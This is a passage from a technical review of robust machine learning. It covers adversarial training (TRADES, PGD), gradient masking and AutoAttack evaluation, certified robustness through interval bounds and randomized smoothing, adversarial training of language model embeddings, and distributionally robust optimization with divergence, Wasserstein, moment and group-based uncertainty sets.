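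The experiments in *SORA* (2026) follow Zhang and colleagues' recommendation for CIFAR-10 and set $\beta$ to 6, with ten PGD steps to maximize the divergence. At that setting, the weighted penalty can easily be larger than the loss on the clean image. For example, if a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, the clean loss is about 0.11 and the weighted penalty is about 1.36.

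Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% for TRADES, compared with about 47% for the best earlier defence under the same kind of attack. They also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries. Later comparisons have been less clear. In results that Cevher presents for CIFAR-10, TRADES beat PGD training by about 2 percentage points under a 40-step PGD attack but was 1 point behind under APGD, a refined version of PGD. Differences this small depend on which attack the evaluator uses.

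### What an attack can and cannot establish

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search might succeed where a weaker one fails. The bound usually falls as the search improves. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% with 20 steps. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2% under 40 steps from one random start to 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starts.

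Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from each dataset. The runs ended at many points in the ball, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no extreme values. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that an isolated point with a much higher loss could exist. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD very probably ends near a local maximum if the network is wide enough and the ball small enough. Neither result rules out a higher maximum elsewhere in the ball.

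Even a perfect search can miss a failure if it maximizes the wrong quantity. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Cevher describes two perturbations of a picture of a dog. Under the first, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.49 and "cat" 0.51, so it misclassifies the picture. Under the second, it gives "dog" 0.26, "cat" 0.24 and two other classes 0.25 each, so it still classifies the picture correctly. Cross-entropy is about 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second, so an attack that maximizes it selects the perturbation that does not fool the network. An attack avoids this problem if it maximizes each wrong class's lead over the correct class separately and keeps the perturbation with the largest lead. If any perturbation in the ball causes a mistake, that one does too.

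Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons for inflated robustness figures. It occurs when the gradient no longer points towards nearby adversarial examples, although they still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference as robust to an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking, through operations without a meaningful gradient, randomness, or computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, using only perturbations within the limits each defence was supposed to withstand. They found no sign of masking in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

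They also listed five warning signs, including a one-step attack that does better than a many-step one, random sampling that finds adversarial examples a gradient search misses, and a classifier that does not fail completely when perturbations may be arbitrarily large. Other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, until *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented a defence that passed it even though its apparent robustness came from masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that a newer defence had a loss surface full of spikes, partly because it applied random processing to each image, and that two existing tests would have exposed the masking.

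Many researchers now evaluate defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses a version on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, each run for 100 iterations with five restarts. When researchers reran published evaluations with AutoAttack, almost all of the robust accuracies were lower than reported. A standard set makes defences easier to compare and prevents authors from choosing a convenient attack. The measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and an attack designed for a specific defence may lower it further.

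### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the classifier's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a certificate, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If every known attack on an image fails but the image has no certificate, it is unknown whether some other perturbation in the ball would change the prediction.

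Interval bounds are the most direct way to obtain a certificate. Each pixel value lies in a known interval, and simple arithmetic carries the intervals through the network. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, and the layer multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$ and adds $b$, then the outputs have

$$\text{midpoints } Wc+b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r,$$

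where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For a single output this is the earlier sum $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the correct class still has the highest score at the unfavourable ends of the final intervals, the image has a certificate.

The intervals are often too wide, because the method ignores how the units depend on each other. Suppose a network has one input $x$, two hidden units with the values $2x$ and $x$, and a final score equal to the first unit minus the second minus 0.15. The classification is correct if the score is positive. The score simplifies to $x-0.15$, so if $x$ is 0.5 and may change by 0.2, the score never falls below 0.15. Interval arithmetic gives 0.6 to 1.4 for the first unit and 0.3 to 0.7 for the second. It then subtracts the highest value of the second unit from the lowest value of the first, although the two cannot occur together, and gets a lower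 limit of −0.25 for the score. The classifier is robust here, but interval bounds cannot prove it. If $x$ may change by only 0.1, the lower limit is 0.05, which is enough to prove robustness.

Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so an ordinary deep network rarely gets useful certificates. Developers can instead train a network to have a low loss at the unfavourable ends of its intervals. This method minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training minimizes a loss that may be lower than the true worst case. A network with a low enough upper bound is certainly robust, but the training also penalizes networks for failures that the loose bounds allow and no permitted input can cause.

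Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis of the network's layers. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other class at most $p_B$. The answer then cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance (the ordinary straight-line distance between two images) of

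$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The formula holds for every network because a shift of the image by a distance $r$ can only do limited damage to $p_A$. The damage is greatest if the region in which the network gives the top answer ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even then the probability of that answer is still

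$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With two classes, the answer changes only when this drops below one half, which happens at $r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, in agreement with the formula for $R$.

If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.32. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.58. Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so the program estimates them by sampling, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ exceeds about 0.99993, which gives a radius of at most 0.95. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognize.

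A radius of 0.32 is not directly comparable to $\varepsilon=8/255$, because the radius is an $\ell_2$ distance and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. A certificate with a radius of 0.32 covers a change to every value only up to about 1.5/255. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier with its repeated votes, not to the underlying network, which may still be easy to fool.

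### Language models

A program cannot add 8/255 to a word. A language model, however, first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes, and an adversary can perturb those numbers. Cohen and colleagues apply the same objective at this point. With $E(x)$ for the embeddings of a text $x$ and $f_\theta$ for the layers above them, it is

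$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

For a model that writes text, $y$ is the desired response and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The gradient calculation works as it does for images. The ball is harder to interpret, because almost none of its points correspond to actual text, and replacing one token with another may move the embedding far outside it. Earlier studies cited by Cohen and colleagues report that even small spelling changes often do this by breaking a word into different tokens. Cohen and colleagues replace the ball with a list of altered spellings or, for tasks that involve writing text, a list of rewordings by another language model.

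Cohen and colleagues trained small add-on modules and other small sets of parameters while keeping the rest of the language model fixed. Without adversarial training, models fine-tuned this way became fragile when data were scarce. On Banking77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank, accuracy on sentences with swapped words dropped in some cases by more than 50% once there were fewer than 1,000 training examples. They report that adversarial training substantially improved results on several benchmarks, and that the improvements were larger than when they retrained the whole model. These tests measure accuracy under typical noise, which can be much higher than accuracy under the worst change in the uncertainty set.

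The perturbation can also be applied at a later layer, where the network's internal activations may represent something closer to meaning than to spelling. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with image networks and found that if nothing limits the size of the activations, a network can make them so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly matters. Perturbations that rotated the activations avoided this problem, but they regularized the networks much less strongly. Perturbing a language model's activations therefore requires a radius that grows with them, or some other way to prevent the model from making the perturbation negligible.

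Certification has made less progress with text. Methods based on interval bounds can certify text classifiers against word substitutions, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that these methods scale naturally to large generative models.

Recent theoretical work examines whether a model could acquire robustness once and keep it on new tasks. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied a simplified transformer, the architecture behind current language models. For each task, the model receives several labelled examples in its prompt and classifies a new input that an adversary has perturbed within an $\ell_2$ ball. Training minimizes the worst-case loss on that input, averaged over many tasks. Kumano proved that a sufficiently deep model trained this way approaches the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve,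 even on new tasks and without further adversarial training. The gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples in the prompt. A model with ordinary training does not approach this error, however many tasks and examples it receives.

In these tasks the features are normally distributed, with means $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ without an adversary and $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$ with one, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ grows with the radius of the ball. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while a second, independent feature has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The second feature is weak but very consistent, so the ordinary classifier gives it a weight of 20 and the first feature a weight of 1. For a radius of 0.54, $\tau$ is 1, and the weights become 0.50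 for the first feature and 0.20 for the second. This change raises the error on clean inputs from about 1% to 14% and lowers the error under attack from more than 99% to about 31%. As with the hundred small weights, the robust classifier relies far less on a signal that the adversary can easily reverse.

Kumano's adversary may alter only the new input, not the labelled examples in the prompt. The restriction matters because changing those examples could make a transformer give an arbitrary answer to an unaltered input, according to 2025 work that Kumano cites. In another 2025 study that Kumano cites, training against short adversarial additions to the prompt improved robustness to longer ones.

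## Distributionally robust optimization: the worst case over probability distributions

Adversarial training changes the examples but keeps their proportions. If 5% of the photographs in a training set show scenes at dusk, they make up 5% of the average that the method minimizes, however badly the model does on them. DRO takes the worst case over the distribution of the data instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(\theta;z)\,].$$

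Here $z$ is an input together with its label, and $U$ is a set of probability distributions. $U$ usually contains every distribution within distance $r$ (the radius) of the training sample's distribution $\hat P$, which gives each of the $n$ examples a probability of $1/n$. Under some definitions of distance, the adversary can only change how often each example occurs, while under others it can create new examples.

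A distribution can have infinitely many parameters, so a direct search through $U$ is rarely possible. Most methods instead solve a dual problem, which replaces the maximization over distributions with a minimization over a few numbers. Any choice of these numbers gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and Kuhn and colleagues give mild conditions under which the smallest bound equals that loss.

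### Sets that only reweight the data

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 950 of 1,000 equally weighted training examples and a loss of 2.0 on the other 50. Its average loss is 0.195. If an adversary can raise each example's probability up to ten times, it maximizes the average loss by putting all the probability on the 50 high-loss examples and 50 of the others, so the worst-case loss is 1.05. If the limit is twenty times, it can put all the probability on the 50 high-loss examples, and the worst-case loss is 2.0.

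The average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure best known from finance. Its dual formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\;\Bigl\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\bigl[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss at the cutoff for the worst share. For $\alpha=0.1$, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + 10 × 0.095 = 1.05. A training program can adjust $\eta$ by gradient steps along with the model's parameters. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ then do not affect the update.

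Instead of a fixed limit on each example's weight, the adversary may have an overall budget. Let $s$ be the ratio of an example's new probability to its old one, and let $\varphi$ be a convex function that is zero at $s=1$. A divergence ball contains every reweighting for which the average of $\varphi(s)$ over the training examples is at most $r$. The choice $\varphi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the KL divergence, which also appears in TRADES, and $\varphi(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. In both cases the worst-case loss equals

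$$\min_{\eta,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\Bigl\{\eta+\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Bigl[\lambda\,\varphi^*\Bigl(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\}, \qquad \varphi^*(t)=\max_{s\ge0}\,\{st-\varphi(s)\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of divergence, and $\eta$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. CVaR is the special case in which $\varphi$ is zero up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond it.

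For KL, solving for $\eta$ leaves a minimization over a single number:

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\;\Bigl\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\bigl[e^{\ell/\lambda}\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The adversary's weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so every example keeps some weight, whereas CVaR gives no weight to examples below its threshold. In the example, a KL radius of 0.021 gives a $\lambda$ of about 2.5, and each bad example gets 2.1 times the weight of a good one. The table shows how large each set must be for the adversary to reach a given worst case.

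| Probability on the 50 bad examples | Worst-case loss | CVaR share $\alpha$ | KL radius | Chi-squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.195 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 50% | 0.021 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 10% | 0.83 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 5% | 3.0 | 19 |

The same radius therefore allows very different shifts in probability under different divergences. Here a KL radius of 3 is just enough for the adversary to put all the probability on the 50 bad examples, but a chi-squared radius of 3 lets it put only about 43% there.

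However large the radius, neither adversary can introduce cases that are absent from the training distribution. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, KL and chi-squared divergence are infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event with zero probability under the reference distribution. If 5% of the photographs show dusk and none show night, a large enough ball contains a distribution in which every photograph shows dusk, but no distribution that includes night scenes. Sets built from labelled groups, the subject of the next section, restrict the adversary further, to changing the groups' shares.

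Some divergences lack this limit. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary may move 5% of the probability to any input in the permitted space, including an unobserved one. If the model's loss on such an input is 10, the worst-case loss in the example is 0.69. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature restricts the adversary to the reference distribution's support. With that restriction, the worst-case loss is 0.29.

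A reweighting adversary also selects examples only by their loss, so it can't distinguish rare but genuine cases from mislabelled ones, and the worst 5% may be mostly labelling errors. Classical robust statistics has the opposite aim of protecting an estimate from outliers, and Kuhn and colleagues note that many of its estimators result from optimizing for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst. Reweighting also has little effect on the training loss once a network has memorized its training data, because the loss is then almost zero on every example. The network may still do badly on new cases of the same rare kind.

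### Small chi-squared balls and the variance penalty

For chi-squared sets, the worst-case loss has an upper limit that needs no search. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence between $Q$ and $\hat P$ is at least the squared difference between the two average losses, divided by the variance of the loss under $\hat P$. It follows that for every $Q$ in the ball

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(\ell)}.$$

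The adversary reaches this limit by changing each example's weight in proportion to the difference between its loss and the average. This works as long as no weight becomes negative, which is true for any small enough radius. In the example the variance is 0.171, so a radius of 0.053 adds 0.095 to the average of 0.195 and gives the 0.29 in the table.

Minimizing the worst case over a small chi-squared ball is therefore the same as minimizing the average loss plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong developed this connection in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives* (2019). They used a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the penalty shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, like the sampling error of an average.

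The worst-case form has a practical advantage over the direct penalty. If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the worst-case loss is also convex, because it is a maximum of weighted averages of convex functions. With the direct penalty, the objective is the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which may not be convex even when the loss is.

The direct penalty can reward a model for getting worse. With a multiplier of 5, the model in the example scores 0.195 + 5 × 0.414 = 2.27, while a model with a loss of 2.0 on every example scores only 2.0. The worst-case form never ranks the second model above the first, because the adversary's weights can't be negative, so a higher loss on some examples can't lower the result.

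### Moving probability to new inputs

Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much sand goes from each place $\hat z$ in the first pile to each place $z$ in the second. If $d$ is the distance between two places, the $p$-Wasserstein distance is

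$$W_p(Q,\hat P)=\Bigl(\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[d(z,\hat z)^p\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=1$ this is the average distance that the probability travels under the plan that minimizes that average. The adversary may move an example's probability to inputs that are not in the training data, and it may move some of the probability farther than the rest, for instance by moving 1% a distance of $100r$ and leaving the other 99% in place. For classification, researchers often assign an infinite distance to label changes, so that only the inputs move.

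Several groups proved versions of the dual formula for these sets:

$$\max_{W_p(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Bigl\{\lambda r^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{z}\bigl\{\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\,d(z,\hat z_i)^p\bigr\}\Bigr\}.$$

The search over distributions turns into $n$ separate searches over inputs, linked only by $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty on distance. For each training example, the adversary finds the input that maximizes the loss minus a penalty that grows with distance from the example.

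Suppose a classifier labels every training image correctly and each image lies 0.2 from the decision boundary. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For $p=1$ and a radius of 0.1, the dual objective is $0.1\lambda+\max(0,\,1-0.2\lambda)$. Its minimum is 0.5, at $\lambda=5$. The adversary reaches this expected loss by moving half the images across the boundary and leaving the other half where they are.

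If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst case for $p=1$ is at most the average loss plus $Lr$. For logistic regression with unbounded inputs this limit is exact, as Soroosh Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues showed in 2015. When $d$ is the largest change in any input value, the worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+r\sum_i|w_i|,$$

which is the common loss with an added penalty on the absolute weights.

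Adversarial training of the same model put this penalty inside the loss, where it had little effect on images with a large margin. With a Wasserstein radius of 8/255 and weights that add up to 6, the average loss rises by 0.19 regardless of the margins, because the adversary can move a tiny share of the examples far enough to overcome even large margins. Pixel values are bounded, so for images 0.19 is an upper bound on the increase.

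Very large Wasserstein sets lead to decisions that disregard the data, a problem similar to the one Savage saw in Wald's rule. Kuhn and colleagues report that an investor who guards against every distribution in a Wasserstein ball should divide the money equally among all assets as the ball's radius grows without limit.

### The training procedure of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi

For a neural network, neither the best price $\lambda$ nor the inner maximum is easy to find. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018), Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi fixed the price instead of the radius. With squared distance as the cost and the labels held constant, the objective is

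$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Bigl[\max_{x'}\bigl\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\bigr\}\Bigr].$$

For each example in a batch, the program starts at $x$ and takes several gradient steps that increase the expression in braces. It then updates the parameters as in PGD training. It omits the projection step because the distance penalty keeps $x'$ near $x$.

One consequence is that examples move by different amounts. Suppose that near some example the loss has slope $g$ and curvature $h$ along a single direction. The adversary then maximizes $g\delta+\tfrac12h\delta^2-\lambda\delta^2$, and the best move is

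$$\delta=\frac{g}{2\lambda-h}, \qquad\text{provided that } \lambda>\frac h2.$$

With a curvature of $h = 1$ and a penalty coefficient of $\lambda = 3$, an example moves by 0.1 if the slope is 0.5 and by 0.2 if the slope is 1. For a linear loss, PGD would move both by the full $\varepsilon$. When $\lambda$ is below $h/2$, the gain grows faster than the penalty, so this approximation has no maximum.

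If the network is smooth and $\lambda$ is more than half its greatest curvature, the inner problem has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. This avoids the problems that local maxima and ties cause in PGD training. The dual formula also provides a certificate, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the 2-Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the training sample. For any $r$, the bound is $\lambda r^2$ plus the value of the penalized objective. If the objective is 0.40 and $\lambda$ is 3, no distribution within a radius of 0.1 has an expected loss above 0.43.

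The condition on $\lambda$ is a serious restriction. A network whose loss curves sharply needs a large $\lambda$, which allows only small perturbations, and a network with kinks has no finite limit on its curvature. The procedure still runs with a smaller $\lambda$, but gradient ascent may miss the maximum, and the computed certificate may then be too low.

### Adversarial training as a special case

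As $p$ increases, the longest moves count for more in the Wasserstein distance, and in the limit only the longest one counts. The $\infty$-Wasserstein distance is the smallest $r$ for which some transport plan moves no probability farther than $r$. Kuhn and colleagues show that the ball of radius $r$ in this distance is equivalent to a transport problem in which moves up to $r$ are free and longer moves are forbidden.

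With the labels fixed, the worst case over this ball is exactly the objective of adversarial training:

$$\max_{W_\infty(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Bigl[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Bigr].$$

The equality follows from two inequalities. For any $Q$ in the ball, some transport plan moves each example by at most $\varepsilon$. The loss at the destination can't exceed the largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of the starting point, so the left side is no larger than the right. Conversely, moving each example to the worst input within $\varepsilon$ produces a distribution in the ball, so the left side is no smaller.

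Adversarial training is thus a form of DRO in which each example has its own budget, and the adversary can't move any of it from one example to another. In the example where the images lie 0.2 from the boundary, an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.1$ causes no errors, although an average budget of 0.1 was enough to misclassify half of them. For any radius, the $\infty$-Wasserstein ball lies inside the 2-Wasserstein ball, which lies inside the 1-Wasserstein ball.

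The identity also shows that adversarial training does not cover noticeable changes in the share of dusk scenes. No distribution in the ball has such a change, because pixel changes of up to 8/255 cannot turn a scene in full daylight into a scene at dusk. A reweighting set contains distributions with a different share of dusk scenes, but none with altered pixels. An ordinary Wasserstein set contains some of both, though changing the share of dusk scenes uses much of the budget if $d$ measures pixel differences. The identity holds only for the exact maximum, which PGD may not find.

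### Sets with known moments

Moment sets require no reference distribution. They contain every distribution with, for example, a given mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which was all that the seller in Scarf's 1958 problem knew about demand. If the seller stocks $k$ units, the worst-case expected shortage is

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(k-\mu)^2}-(k-\mu)\Bigr).$$

For a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a stock of 120, this is 4.1 units, compared with 1.7 if demand follows a normal distribution. The dual problem is to find a parabola that lies on or above the shortage for every possible demand and has the lowest expected value, which depends only on $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The best parabola touches the shortage curve at two points, about 92 and 148. The worst distribution has all its probability at these two points, with a 15% chance of the higher value.

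The adversary can choose any distribution with the specified mean and variance. One such distribution has demand always equal to either 92 or 148, which is implausible and which a few hundred sales records could rule out. Those records would make the estimates of the mean and variance more precise, but the set would still contain the two-point distribution. Kuhn and colleagues give this as one reason researchers turned to sets with an adjustable radius around the data.

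In *Extreme-Case Distorted Utility under Moment Ambiguity*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) say one benefit of such worst cases is that people can read them as a small set of stress scenarios. They also show that the worst distribution can be continuous when the objective weights some parts of the range of outcomes more than others.

### A radius that shrinks with the data

To obtain statistical guarantees, researchers usually choose a radius just large enough that, with high probability, the set contains the distribution that produced the sample, or at least the worst-case loss exceeds the true average loss. One version reverses the two arguments of the KL divergence. The resulting ball contains the distributions that pass a standard goodness-of-fit test on the data. With more data, the test rejects more distributions and the set shrinks.

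For the chi-squared ball, a radius of $2.7/n$ makes the worst-case loss equal to the usual 95% upper confidence limit for the average loss. With the 1,000 examples above, the adversary can then raise the share of bad cases from 5% to 6.1%. With 100,000 examples in the same proportions, it can raise the share only to 5.1%. If winter doubles the share of dusk photographs to 10%, the new distribution lies outside both balls, and it is farther outside the one built from 100,000 examples.

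The Wasserstein radius shrinks too, though often very slowly. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews a well-known guarantee whose radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ for data with $d>2$ dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. Later results improve the rate to $1/\sqrt n$ for linear models and some other cases, partly because they no longer require the set to contain the true distribution.

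Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that most of these guarantees make DRO a tool against overfitting rather than against substantial shifts. They mention a few exceptions with a constant radius, such as a 2023 result by Waïss Azizian and colleagues. I think their conclusion is right, because sampling error disappears as data accumulate but the difference between the training environment and a new one does not.

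### A radius for an expected shift

If we know that the new distribution will lie at a distance $D$ from the old one, the obvious choice of radius is $r=D$. With enough data, the set then contains the new distribution whatever the direction of the shift, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under the new distribution. A smaller radius may exclude the new distribution, while a larger one also protects against shifts that will not happen.

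Li, Mao and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound for the 1-Wasserstein distance. With high probability, the excess loss of the DRO solution under the new distribution, compared with the best possible decision there, is at most

$$L\cdot\max(D-r,\,0)\;+\;\Lambda_r\;+\;(J_S-J_T)\;+\;\text{a sampling error of order } 1/\sqrt n.$$

The first term is the part of the shift that the set doesn't cover, multiplied by the greatest rate $L$ at which the loss can change. $\Lambda_r$, the penalty for caution, is the worst-case loss over the ball minus the average loss on the training distribution, both for the decision that is best for the training distribution. $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the lowest achievable losses under the old and new distributions, and their difference doesn't depend on the method.

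This bound is weaker evidence for DRO than it appears. For $r=D$, the first term vanishes and $\Lambda_D+(J_S-J_T)$ remains. The decision that is best for the training distribution satisfies the same limit by the definition of $\Lambda_D$, and ordinary training finds that decision when data are plentiful. The paper's example shows that DRO may gain nothing. The loss is $|1-xz|$, the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and $z$ is always 1 in training. Ordinary training chooses $x=1$, and so does DRO for every radius below 1.

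Robust satisficing, an alternative that Li, Mao and colleagues compare with DRO, has no radius. The user specifies an acceptable loss $\tau$, slightly above the best achievable loss on the training data. The method then looks for the decision with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\qquad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

In the same illustration, a tolerated loss of 0.4 leads to $x=0.6$. If $z$ changes from 1 to 2, robust satisficing has a loss of 0.2, compared with 1 for the other two methods. If $z$ instead falls to 0.5, it does worse, with a loss of 0.7 against 0.5.

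The comparison of bounds favours DRO when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the radius can match the size exactly. It favours robust satisficing when the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. If $k$ is half of $L$, for example, the actual shift must be at least twice the estimate. In a model of stock distribution with rising demand, robust satisficing had the lower total cost when the first round of orders was cheap and the estimated shift was far too small. Its advantage shrank as those orders became more expensive, and reversed when the estimate was too large. Li, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may not have this kind of information, and that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift.

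Other recent proposals estimate the radius from past errors. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a radius for current conditions, so that a chosen share of forecast errors falls within it. For a share of 90%, the training loss is 0.9 times the amount by which an error exceeds the radius, or 0.1 times the amount by which it falls short. A separate penalty on the size of the set prevents the radius from growing unnecessarily. The radius can therefore increase in turbulent periods, but it accounts only for the kinds of change that appear in past forecast errors.

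*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests each candidate radius by solving the DRO problem and checking how often the resulting worst-case loss covers the average loss on fixed batches of data. The list of candidates doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so a persistent error in the model can still lead to a large radius. In the paper's test problem, a buyer faces demand between 0 and 1. A radius of 1 includes every possible distribution, which amounts to buying the maximum. The paper cautions that covering the average loss of a finite batch is not the same as covering the true expected loss, let alone containing the whole distribution.

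### Limiting where the adversary can spend its budget

Another way to make DRO less cautious, besides shrinking the radius, is to set separate budgets for different regions. A Wasserstein ball has a single global budget, so the adversary can leave probability in place where the data are reliable and use the whole budget where the decision is most sensitive. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the space into regions and give each one its own budget for moving probability that starts there. The dual formula keeps its form, with a separate multiplier $\lambda$ for each region.

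They tested the idea by placing two fire stations in a long, narrow city, with each station responsible for one part of it. They wanted a short average distance from each station to the incidents in its area. To choose the budgets, they assumed that the true distribution belonged to a known family, simulated samples from its members, and measured how far each sample lay from its source. A confidence level of 70% gave a radius of 0.319 for the ordinary ball and budgets of 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109 for the three regions. The adversary can no longer use more than 0.195 to move incidents out of any one region, but the regional budgets add up to 0.404, more than the single radius, so the new set is not simply a smaller ball.

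In 100 trials with 100 incidents each, the regional set gave a lower true expected cost than the ordinary ball in 93% of trials for one station and 68% for the other. Papagoudis and Boskos have no finite-sample guarantee for these sets yet, and the sets' calibration depends on the assumed family of distributions. The true distribution in the experiment belonged to that family, so the trials measure protection against sampling error. If the distribution shifts unexpectedly, the regional budgets could exclude the new one. Excluding distributions also takes the set further from the very large one that Richens and Everitt's theorems assume.

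## Training for the worst-off group

A divergence ball lets the adversary give more weight to any examples with high losses, whether or not they have anything in common. Group DRO restricts the adversary to groups that the developer names in advance. It can change each group's share of the data but not the mix of examples within a group. If $P_1,\dots,P_m$ are the distributions of the groups, the uncertainty set contains all their mixtures:

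$$U=\Bigl\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Bigr\}.$$

The expected loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst-case risk is the highest group loss. No radius limits how far the mixture can be from the training distribution, so a group with 1% of the training data can have all the probability in the worst case.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used the method against spurious correlations, patterns that hold for most training examples but not in general. For instance, photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a classifier can do well on average by recognizing the background. Sagawa and colleagues formed one group for each combination of a label and a misleading attribute, such as waterbirds on land. The classifier needs these group labels only during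 training.

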